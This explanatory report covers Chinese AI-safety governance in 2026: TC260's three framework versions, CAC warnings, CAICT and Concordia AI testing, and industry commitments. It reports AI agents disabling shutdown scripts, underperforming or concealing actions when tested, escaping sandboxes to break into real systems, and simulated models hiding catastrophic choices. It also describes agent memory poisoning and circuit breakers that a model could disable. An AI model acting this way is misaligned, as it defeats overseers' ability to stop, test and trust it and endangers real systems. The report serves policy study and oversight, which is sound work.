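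Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, worries about China falling behind. In a company announcement that 财经网 published as *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China must have its own version. He argued that if a rival can see every weakness in Chinese systems and China cannot, the defenders will always be too late.

Zhou was launching such a product, and claimed that it matched Mythos and had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105. Those counts do not show that the two are equal, because they do not measure how hard the flaws were to find. But his argument does not depend on the product. If attackers can get a powerful hacking model, defenders have good reason to want one too, and this pushes China towards building the capability that worries Chen.

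Confidence in the state may also make extinction seem less plausible. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), originally a New York Times report, describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up those responsible. Newtalk's *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑* (2026) quotes the technology writer Afra Wang, from the same report, asking how anyone could persuade a Party with such effective control over society to fear an AI running inside a computer.

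A powerful state could probably shut down a misbehaving AI system in a Chinese data centre if officials noticed in time. It would have far more trouble with one running on servers abroad or copied to many places. A shutdown would also become more disruptive as banks and power companies came to depend on the system. Control over people helps with some of these problems, but it doesn't help officials identify which of a million ordinary-looking processes is the dangerous one.

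### What changed in 2026

Concern about loss of control was already growing before 2026. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found both this concern and worry about the abuse of open-source models in the standards roadmap TC260 published in September 2025. Two developments in 2026 then made the subject harder to put off.

The arrival of models that were very good at hacking seems to have impressed the security establishment most, because they fitted a threat it already understood. Officials could see why a foreign model that finds large numbers of software flaws could endanger a power grid without accepting any theory about superintelligence.

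The other was a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and entered real computer systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and the UN's scientific panel on AI made this the subject of its first brief, according to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026). It became difficult to treat the problem as an American one after a similar incident with a Chinese model in August. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, or sealed test area, at Britain's AI Security Institute.

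Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, drew on both developments at a press conference on 1 September. She listed five kinds of AI risk, according to 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Under the second, she said that the risk of "extreme loss of control" had begun to appear and called for a high degree of vigilance. Her list also included unreliable output, insecure agents, job losses, easier access to risky biological research, and foreign "technological hegemony". Her bureau probably drafted the 2023 rules on generative AI, so she may influence the next rule more than a better-known scientist would.

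CAICT's position moved as well. Hu Naying (2026), deputy head of the safety governance department at CAICT's AI institute, published the essay *AI越界警示* in a Xinhua newspaper on 28 October. She reported that CAICT had rerun tests of this kind and that, under certain conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems.

Hu thought that the models' abilities had outgrown the constraints on them, and that China should act while the risk was still small in scale. But she did not think their behavior proved a general loss of control, let alone that they were conscious. She pointed out that some tests were run without the safeguards found in public products, and that looking up published test answers is much less harmful than breaking into a working system.

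She recommended cutting a model's network connection rather than relying on an instruction not to go online, and having people confirm any action involving money, important data or production equipment. She also said highly autonomous models should undergo independent testing before release, and that developers should test them again after a major update or when they gain new tools or permissions.

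Hu did not give the risk a new rank, but by CAICT's own criteria, agents that exceed their authority now look like a high priority, because the behaviour appears in existing systems and could do serious harm. The distant prospect of a general intelligence seizing control could keep its existing rank. Ranking the two risks separately would let CAICT respond to the new evidence without conceding that its original judgement was wrong.

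### Belief or official wording?

Chinese experts have strong reasons to use the language of their leaders, so their public statements may not reflect what they think. Hu, for example, wrote in her essay that AI risk was spreading from harmful content to autonomous behaviour that oversteps its limits. Eight weeks earlier, Wang had described a leap from "generating harmful content" to "autonomously taking action". Officials were evidently using this framing, and anyone writing for a Xinhua newspaper would have known it.

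Some of what Hu reported is harder to explain in that way. CAICT worked to reproduce the incidents, and it had added loss of control to its safety benchmark in February, five months before Xi's speech on human control. Organisations seldom build tests for a danger they regard as pure rhetoric, though they sometimes do so because they expect a ministry to want them. The work therefore shows that CAICT took the subject seriously, but not how likely its engineers think a disaster is.

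Timing is the strongest evidence that Zeng and Yao were not just copying official language. Zeng was warning about extinction in 2023, more than a year before TC260's first safety framework raised the possibility of AI one day competing with humans for control.

Experts may even have influenced Xi. In 2021 the science ministry's expert committee, which included Zeng, called for AI to be "always under human control", and Xi used almost the same words five years later. The phrase is too common to prove a connection, and similar wording alone cannot show who followed whom.

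Sceptics can also cite official language. In the same July speech, Xi criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. It is therefore politically safe for a scholar to dismiss American warnings as a way to hold China back, and a scholar who does so may be sincere or merely prudent. Statements by sceptics and by alarmed scientists should be read with equal caution.

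Chen's article suggests that ministers have some room to choose which AI risks they emphasize, rather than only repeating the official line. Xi had spoken about human control two months earlier, and TC260 released a framework naming loss of control as a core risk the day after Chen's article. Chen left loss of control off his list and instead named propaganda, hacking and espionage, which his ministry is responsible for countering.

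## What do the official safety frameworks say about loss of control?

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version of its Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and all three versions cover loss of control. The first version described it as something a future, self-aware AI might cause. The third describes models that have already disabled the scripts meant to shut them down.

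The framework does not directly bind anyone, but TC260 develops technical standards from it, and regulators can measure companies against it before any standard exists.

### Three accounts of the same danger

TC260 released version 1.0 of its framework on 9 September 2024. It was China's first framework of this kind, and AI Safety in China found that it discussed frontier risks at some length. The passage on loss of control was speculative. According to The Straits Times' summary, TC260 could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Geopolitechs lists this scenario among the indirect effects of AI, alongside job losses, data centres' electricity use and students' overreliance on AI. Developers could do little with the warning in 2024 because there is no agreed test for self-awareness.

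In Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, TC260 kept the scenario but added a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which the AI would gather resources, replicate and seek power. If models improve gradually, regulators can tighten the rules as warning signs appear, but a sudden leap could leave them with only the safeguards they had already built.

TC260 also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose". The CAC chose to post the commentary, so it was evidently comfortable with a strong reading of the principle. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes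 in 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026 and draws on actual incidents. A boxed passage cites industry reports of three kinds of "unexpected autonomous behaviour":

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to do so.
- Some models noticed that they were in an evaluation, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a more favourable result.
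- Some models, trying to raise their test scores, used flaws in the test environment to get out of it and broke into real systems outside.

TC260's explanation of the danger has also changed. According to the main text of 3.0, a model may break rules, take permissions it was never given or deceive its testers to complete a task. It needs neither self-awareness nor a wish for power to do so. For example, a model may disable a shutdown script because the script would stop it from finishing its task.

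This version of the problem is much more useful to regulators because engineers can test for it. An engineer can give a model a long task, order it to stop halfway through, and see whether it stops.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What AI might do | Gain resources, copy itself, seek power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Refuse shutdown, hide abilities, attack outside systems |
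| When | In the future | In the future | Already, in some models |
| Governing principle | None on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same, with agents singled out as a prominent risk |

In Version 3.0, TC260 now lists this behaviour as a flaw in models, alongside invented facts and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. It still mentions AI escaping human control as a possible effect on society.

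TC260 attributes the cases in the box to "individual models" and does not estimate how often such cases occur. The cases still show that the behaviour is possible, which was the main uncertainty in 2024.

### AI that speeds up its own improvement

In the preface to 3.0, TC260 warns that AI already shows signs of "self-acceleration", meaning that AI helps engineers build a better AI, which then helps them build the next one faster. It wants people to watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control.

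This is one way the "leap" in version 2.0 could happen. It is also a problem for TC260, which revises its framework every September on the assumption that a year is a short enough interval. If each generation of models arrives faster than the last, a risk that is speculative in one edition could cause an incident before the next, as more or less happened with models refusing shutdown.

TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" and does not propose slowing AI development, but it also asks for timely action against risks to human survival and development. It calls for active research into shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, but does not announce any such rules. It recommends the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, among other forums, for cooperation on AI governance in general.

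### Three classes of risk

TC260 has sorted risks by their origin since version 1.0. In 3.0 the classes are:

1. **Inherent risks** come from defects in the technology itself, including models, algorithms, training data and computing equipment.
2. **Application risks** arise when people use AI, whether through accident, carelessness or deliberate abuse.
3. **Derivative risks** are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, up to AI escaping human control.

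The second class has changed most visibly and now opens with separate sections on agents and on "embodied" AI (systems with a physical body, such as robots). Wen Yuheng, the CUPL scholar, explained the change in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV. Wen argued that earlier technology mostly brought events from the physical world into cyberspace, whereas an agent's actions in cyberspace can now affect the physical world in turn.

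TC260 identifies four weak points in an agent: its identity and permissions, its reasoning and planning, the tools it uses, and its memory. These can combine so that a company loses control of its agent, even if the agent never pursues a goal of its own. For example, an attacker could plant a false instruction in the memory of an office agent, causing it to misunderstand its next task. If an administrator has given the agent too much access, it could then delete the company's accounts.

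Under cybersecurity, TC260 describes a different case, in which an agent with a legitimate task decides on its own to attack another system in order to finish the task. TC260 says this could cause a large-scale incident without warning. It explains that a mistake in reasoning becomes an actual attack when the agent can already reach a network, run programs and change files, and neither the sandbox nor the monitoring is good enough to stop it.

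The classes are based on where a risk comes from and indicate little about how severe it is. Foreign export controls that cut off China's chip supply count as an inherent risk, in the same class as a model that refuses to shut down. Version 1.0 sorted risks without grading them, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). Version 2.0 introduced a grading system.

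### Grading an example

Under the principles in 3.0, the grade of a risk depends on what the AI is used for, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Countermeasures should match the grade.

An imaginary agent maintains an electricity company's computers. It reads error logs, writes fixes and installs them on the servers that control power for three million people. Forty engineers use the agent.

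The agent's use is high-risk because a bad repair could cause a blackout. Its level of intelligence is also high because it plans long tasks and carries them out alone. Its scale is harder to judge, since it has forty users, but a regulator should probably count the three million people who would lose power. Counted that way, the agent scores high on all three factors and should face the strictest measures.

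A company might have 200 researchers using a frontier model it has built but not released. The model may be the most capable system in the country, yet its use is ordinary research and its scale is tiny. It would get a middling risk grade if a regulator averaged the three factors, but the highest grade if the worst factor decided. For frontier safety, the rule for combining the factors therefore matters more than the factors themselves.

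Including intelligence is an improvement on the 2022 algorithm rules, which are based mainly on a service's audience and data. But DLA Piper noted that version 1.0 had already proposed future rules for systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a prescribed level.

Sheehan and Singer found the grading system in Framework 2.0 "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 wanted each sector's regulators to adapt it. That could work for the electricity company's agent, since an energy regulator knows how much harm a blackout can do. It is less clear who would grade a general-purpose model, which belongs to no sector.

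### The regulatory sandbox and the appendix on agents

In this debate, "sandbox" can mean a sealed test environment, like the one Kimi K3 got around in August, or a regulatory sandbox, a legal arrangement for trying out new products under relaxed rules.

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework has a section on building a regulatory sandbox that is "flexible, dynamic and controllable". Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, said that sandboxes give innovators room to make and correct errors, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li linked this to agile governance and described officials as running alongside the technology.

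Regulatory trials suit products whose mistakes stay small. A regulator could let a hospital try an AI assistant on one ward and end the trial if the assistant gave bad advice. If a model might break into outside systems, a trial is only as safe as the technical sandbox around the model, because officials cannot recall a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

TC260 devotes the longest of the three appendices to a risk management framework for agents. It takes up about nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with about three for the appendix on grading. Wen linked this emphasis to models' shift since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

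### Who wrote the framework, and whether anyone must obey it

The CAC has guided the work throughout, but the organisers have changed. For version 2.0, the national computer emergency response centre brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies. Alibaba and Huawei were among those acknowledged. For version 3.0, TC260 organised the drafting, and 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre among the bodies involved, so the regulator's in-house specialists had a prominent part in the latest text.

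The framework is not a law or regulation, nor is it a national standard, as DataGuidance's *China: Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* pointed out about the first version. The CAC called version 2.0 a "technical document" of the standards committee. News reports can make the framework sound more official than it is. For example, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) states that "the Chinese government" issued version 3.0.

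Wen told CCTV that companies have reason to follow the framework even though it is not mandatory, because regulators can measure companies against it and customers may trust a company that follows it voluntarily. The pressure from regulators is real because a company needs the CAC's approval to launch a chatbot. It is also unpredictable, because two officials can use the framework to check different parts of a company.

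Some of the text may be written for foreign readers. TC260 drew up version 1.0 to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the introduction to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), and it publishes an English translation with each edition. Sheehan and Singer considered whether version 2.0 was written for foreign readers and concluded that its main audience was domestic. They noted that TC260 released it during China's own Cybersecurity Week, a week before the UN meetings, and that the first version had quickly led to Chinese standards.

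### From a framework to an inspection

A warning in the framework acquires practical force in stages:

1. TC260 describes a risk and recommends a response.
2. It works out which standards are missing. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it published a draft map of the standards needed to put the framework into practice.
3. It recruits drafters. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.
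4. The standards authorities issue the finished text as either a mandatory or a recommended standard.
5. A regulator builds the standard into a procedure that companies have to pass, as the CAC did with the security assessment for public chatbots.

Standards on labelling AI-generated content have already taken effect. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States will with the comparable framework from its National Institute of Standards and Technology.

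Standards can also start with industry. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV that industry bodies could collect examples of good practice, share news of incidents, and bring AI users and security companies together to write group standards. Some of those standards could later become industry or national ones.

Li described three layers of checking for the last stage. The company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators review some cases and do spot checks. China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic supports, according to The Straits Times.

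Labelling is comparatively easy to inspect, because inspectors can see whether a picture has a label. To inspect for loss of control, they need tests that provoke the behaviour and specialists who can interpret the results. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, said China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The guardrail tests are the most relevant to loss of control. Until specialists develop them, a standard could require companies to restrain their models but leave inspectors with little to check.

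Work on agents has moved furthest. A major standards body published a 90-page report in 2026 that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarised reports by Bloomberg and others that officials were preparing a wide set of standards, partly to deal with AI that could escape human control. The reports gave no timetable. The planned coverage of development could matter because the 2023 Measures leave out models not yet offered to the public.

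### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

In May 2026, before version 3.0, the CAC issued joint guidelines on agents, which The Straits Times describes as a step from general principles towards more specific rules. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by agents, intervene, block it and recover afterwards. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

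This definition is modest because it treats an agent going wrong while running as an ordinary fault, and useful because it gives developers four abilities to build. "Recover" may be the most demanding, because a company can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't take back a payment or an email as easily.

The guidelines also say that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does by itself. Read strictly, this could require users to approve every small step in a long task, which would defeat the purpose of an agent. It could also mean only that users must be able to stop the agent. Hu Naying of CAICT later advised having people confirm only certain sensitive actions, which is a sensible middle position and would be easier to inspect.

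### The regulator's warning of September 2026

On 1 September, two weeks before version 3.0, Wang Lihong of the CAC warned of "extreme loss of control" at a press conference. According to a CCTV report republished by 光明网, she cited recent incidents at several technology giants in which agents got out of safety evaluations and attacked real production systems. TC260 later cited much the same evidence.

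She also explained that models that quickly find new software flaws can outpace traditional security, which relies on patching known flaws and on fixed rules for recognising attacks. Her other example was OpenClaw, an agent that became popular in early 2026 and can run commands and fetch files with system-level permissions. Attackers who take over such an agent can use it to spy on its owner or to reach other machines on the network.

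Her remarks on biology were milder. She said that AI makes it easier to enter ethically risky fields such as biology and genetics, and that people might cross the limits of research ethics. TC260 had already made a similar point in version 2.0, but had also given a much more alarming warning that extremists and terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It had recommended keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. An official who warns about research ethics may be thinking of an irresponsible laboratory rather than a terrorist, and the two call for different safeguards.

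The foreign ministry was no more specific when a reporter asked on 15 September how China assessed the risk that someone might use AI to make biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited the release of version 3.0 the day before and said that measures against loss of control needed timely improvement, according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026). He did not assess the biological risk.

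Wang's list included "technological hegemony", under which she accused certain countries of producing false test reports on AI models to smear other countries' technology. She did not identify any report. But Chinese officials were themselves relying on reported failures of frontier models for their own warning. If each government accepts bad test results only for the other side's models, testing may not settle these questions, and shared rules on catastrophic risk will be hard to build.

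### Are the countermeasures as precise as the risks?

The most pointed criticism of the framework is that TC260 describes dangers in detail but responds to them vaguely. Sheehan and Singer made this criticism of how version 2.0 handles open-source models. TC260 had warned that flaws could spread from a base model to everything built on it and that criminals could train malicious versions, but its technical response was only that the assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

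Version 2.0 was more concrete about loss of control. It called for human control at critical stages and for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. According to Geopolitechs, developers were also to have a way to return to an earlier version of a model.

The incidents in version 3.0 show how circuit breakers might fail. If a breaker is a program on the same machine as the model, a model that disables shutdown scripts may be able to disable the breaker too. The breaker has to be somewhere the model cannot reach, such as a separate system that controls its power or network connection. TC260 says more generally that the behaviour in these incidents challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI.

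Version 3.0 gives more space to advice than to risks. In the Chinese text, the catalogue of risks takes up about 11 pages, while technical countermeasures, governance measures and safety guidelines take up about 20, not counting the appendix on agents. TC260 has thus made a serious attempt to answer the criticism as it applies to agents, and the May guidelines help by naming abilities that developers need.

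The framework does less about the largest risks. For AI that accelerates its own improvement, the preface calls for attention and vigilance, which is hard to turn into a standard. A usable standard would specify a measurement, such as the share of a developer's research that AI carries out by itself, and what the developer must do when that share passes a certain level. For catastrophic risk, the principles propose research into shared rules. This accurately reflects the current situation, but a company with a dangerous model could not use it to decide whether to release the model.

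Testing is the hardest part to fix. Li's three layers of checking all depend on evaluations that reveal what a model can do, but TC260 reports that some models show less than their full abilities when they detect a test. A company's good-faith assessment, a third party's review and a regulator's spot check could all miss what such a model can do.

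## What do safety researchers contribute to the rules?

Before inspectors can enforce a rule against loss of control, someone has to decide which abilities to test, how to test them, and what result should stop a release. Chinese safety researchers have been working on these questions since at least 2024. Much of what they write is specific enough for an official to copy into a standard, though none of it binds companies.

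Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI produce a large share of this work. Shanghai AI Lab is state-backed, and its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. Concordia AI, which calls itself an independent social enterprise, tests models, holds conferences and publishes its newsletter.

### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025 the two published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary manual for companies that build general-purpose models. (Despite the similar name, it has no formal connection with TC260's Safety Governance Framework.) The project's website, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists four kinds of risk:

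- misuse, when people deliberately exploit a model to do harm
- loss of control
- accidents, when an operator or a model makes a mistake in critical infrastructure and the failure spreads
- systemic risks, when institutions cannot keep up with the widespread use of AI

The lab tests models in seven areas. Four are fairly familiar: hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, and self-replication. The other three are "scheming", which covers lying under pressure and deliberately doing badly in a test; AI research that escapes human direction; and fraud by groups of agents. None of the tests directly measures accidents in power stations or hospitals.

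The manual uses two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, such as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to a red line. The idea appeared in December 2024 in *Towards AI-45° Law*, which argues that safety should improve as fast as capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a chart. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing.

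Developers are supposed to check whether a model has reached these thresholds throughout its life. In the first version, as James Zhang and colleagues describe it, a company predicts what a model will be able to do before building it, tests it before release, and keeps monitoring it afterwards. The company then places the model in one of three zones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain what each zone requires in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion to the manual's 2026 second version.

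| Zone | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- |
| Green | Release the model with standard safety measures |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and get authorisation first. Safeguards can include checking who the customers are, filtering requests and answers, and controlling where people use the model |
| Red | Take extraordinary measures, such as restricting development or release |

A developer whose model is too risky should keep reducing the risk and re-evaluating the model until the risk is acceptable. Since the manual is voluntary, a company's own managers presumably authorise its yellow-zone models.

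The companion also explains how to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Tse and colleagues consider where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could absorb the damage. Under these criteria, a hypothetical model that finds unknown flaws in hospital software might belong in the yellow zone if the developer offers it only to security teams it has checked and hospitals usually repair flaws within days. It could belong in the red zone if anyone could use it and hospitals took a year to make repairs.

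This approach is more realistic than a threshold based only on a model's size. But Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each factor, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones. A regulator would need more precise criteria to fine a company for crossing a red line.

Shanghai AI Lab published its first results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025). No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research either, but most were persuasive enough to cross the yellow line for manipulation.

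The reassuring result on hacking was soon out of date. In late 2025, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and two other institutions tested seven frontier models on PACEbench, a set of simulated networks with real defences. Concordia AI reported that no model got past defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. Less than a year later, TC260 cited reports that models had broken into real systems. The lab has since published an update, F1.5, with newer models and tests.

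### Concordia AI's risk index

Shanghai AI Lab's reports assess models at one point in time, while Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks them over time. The platform covers models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and monitors four areas of risk: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

Concordia AI uses existing tests to give each model a capability score and a safety score in each area. It also calculates a Risk Index. Its summary of the first report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, does not give the formula, but a model that becomes more capable without becoming safer would presumably get a higher index. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally scored far higher than other models on capability and about the same on safety.

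The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. These are some of the tests behind it:

| Test | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyBench | Solving hacking puzzles | Top score rose from 25 to 40 in a year |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in biology lab procedures | Four models beat human experts |
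| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of requests; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 methods of getting around safety training | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

The biology results are the most worrying because some models had outperformed human experts on particular laboratory tasks, and many would answer most of the harmful questions they were asked. However, these are written tests, and while a model that spots a mistake in a procedure can help a trained biologist, a novice would also have to do the lab work by hand.

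Over the year, the highest Risk Index rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for hacking and 17 percent for chemistry. The index is calculated from test scores, and nobody knows how those scores relate to the chance of a disaster, so the 50 percent rise does not mean that an AI takeover became 50 percent more likely. The index is more useful for comparing companies. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas. Concordia AI reported that the risk scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell for biology, hacking and chemistry, but it did not report the same decline for loss of control.

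By the first quarter of 2026, results on misuse and loss of control had begun to diverge. Concordia AI wrote in a headline on 29 May that safeguards against misuse were improving while "loss-of-control safety stagnates", according to the archive of its *AI Safety in China*. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of dangerous questions and teach a model to refuse them, and refusal rates in 2025 were low enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. There is no comparable list of the ways an agent might deceive its operators.

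The loss-of-control score may also be the least reliable of the four. Concordia AI sensibly uses honesty as an early warning sign, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. But a question-and-answer test of honesty would not necessarily reveal the kind of behavior seen in 2026, when agents broke out of test environments.

On 12 August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This is compatible with its May finding that safeguards had improved, because a model's abilities can grow faster than its defences. But Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so unless it recalculated the older scores with the new method, some of the increase could come from the change in measurement.

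### CAICT's tests of coding models

In November 2025, CAICT published tests of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low, and one "controllable". The tests came out alongside the report in which CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

The tests covered three tasks. When people without expertise asked for attack software in ordinary language, they got working code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do harm without changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of requests that used advanced tricks to get around their safeguards. When testers supplied code and asked for a malicious rewrite, the models resisted 53.7 percent of the time. The models made errors in the third task, explaining code in words, but it offered less scope for abuse.

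These ratings seem to conflict with Shanghai AI Lab's finding four months earlier that no model had crossed a yellow line for hacking, because the two organisations measured different things. The lab tested whether a model could carry out a difficult attack, whereas CAICT tested how readily a model would help an amateur with a simpler one. A moderately skilled model that never refuses could do well on the lab's test and badly on CAICT's, so a regulator who adopted only one test would miss part of the danger.

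CAICT's testing has been uneven. It observed in the same report that Chinese evaluations concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks. In 2025 it published results only on coding models and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), although its 2024 benchmark was broader. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. Concordia AI reported that these agents rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse harmful tasks. A security assessment that covers only text would therefore miss the more serious weakness.

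### What the companies promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of AIIA, the industry alliance. They included the three developers whose models CAICT tested eleven months later. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now Z.AI) were among the 17. James Zhang and colleagues also list ByteDance.

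The companies pledged to fund dedicated safety teams, test models before release, protect their data and equipment, become more transparent, and research frontier safety. Their testing was to include red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. CAICT then asked them to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples and encouraged the companies to share their methods for evaluating risk.

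That request made the commitments more than symbolic. But CAICT wanted the details to compile good practices for the industry, which it can do without telling the public what each company does.

The promises have since become more specific. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, companies signed a version that called for stronger assessment of the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". Five of them had not signed the first version. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek did not sign the second. In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on AI agents.

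Chinese companies' public disclosure about safety has been patchy. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but did not publish the results. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered the survey for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety report, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The American company xAI and the French company Mistral did not answer either. Z.AI has been more open, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that it had begun to share more about how it assesses risk.

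The AIIA commitments also emphasize thresholds less than the 2024 Seoul AI summit pledges, which three Chinese companies signed. Without a threshold, a company that finds a dangerous ability, makes some fixes and releases the model can say it kept its promise. CAICT's poor results for coding models therefore do not prove that anyone broke the commitments. The Seoul pledges are stricter, but AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them and that compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

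### Institutes without a regulator's powers

At least abroad, China's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute is a network, whereas the British institute is part of the government. Leading institutions announced the network, called the China AI Safety and Development Association, at an event during the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where Xue Lan presented it as China's equivalent of such institutes.

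Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of AI, CAICT and another government-affiliated think tank. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao leads, also belongs.

The members can do serious research. For example, researchers from Tsinghua and Yao's institute ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 models made decisions in situations such as wars and pandemics. Many models chose a catastrophic action without any malicious instruction and then tried to hide it. Models that reasoned better were often more deceptive.

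The association's role is less clear. At its launch it claimed government backing, but no official had publicly endorsed it, and Concordia AI questioned what mandate it had in China and whether it could test models itself. In July 2025 it convened the session at which companies updated their safety commitments, so it can evidently bring them together. But as an association, it cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. If it found something dangerous, it would have to persuade the CAC or a ministry to act.

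A network has one advantage over a single office, because it can draw on engineers, policy scholars and CAICT's contacts in the ministries, but it makes responsibility harder to assign. A foreign official with urgent information about a Chinese model might not know which member to call, or whether that member could act.

Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is a more ordinary research organisation with close links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks, has 21 authors. Twenty list the institute as an affiliation, and 17 of those also belong to the academy's BrainCog Lab. The institute also has practical products, including a tool for checking the security of the OpenClaw agent.

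Beijing-AISI has an English abbreviation that resembles the names of government institutes abroad, but it has no power to regulate. It can publish worrying results and use Zeng's standing to draw attention to them. Shanghai AI Lab is in a similar legal position, though Zhou Bowen's seat at TC260 gives it more direct access to the people who write standards.

### A shared report on frontier AI

Lawyers, companies and safety researchers worked together on the World Internet Conference report of November 2026. Zeng Yi co-led the report with Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the contributors included staff from the model developer MiniMax and the French safety organisation SaferAI.

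A much smaller group from Renmin University, Zeng's institute, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference wrote the text. The other experts supplied material or comments.

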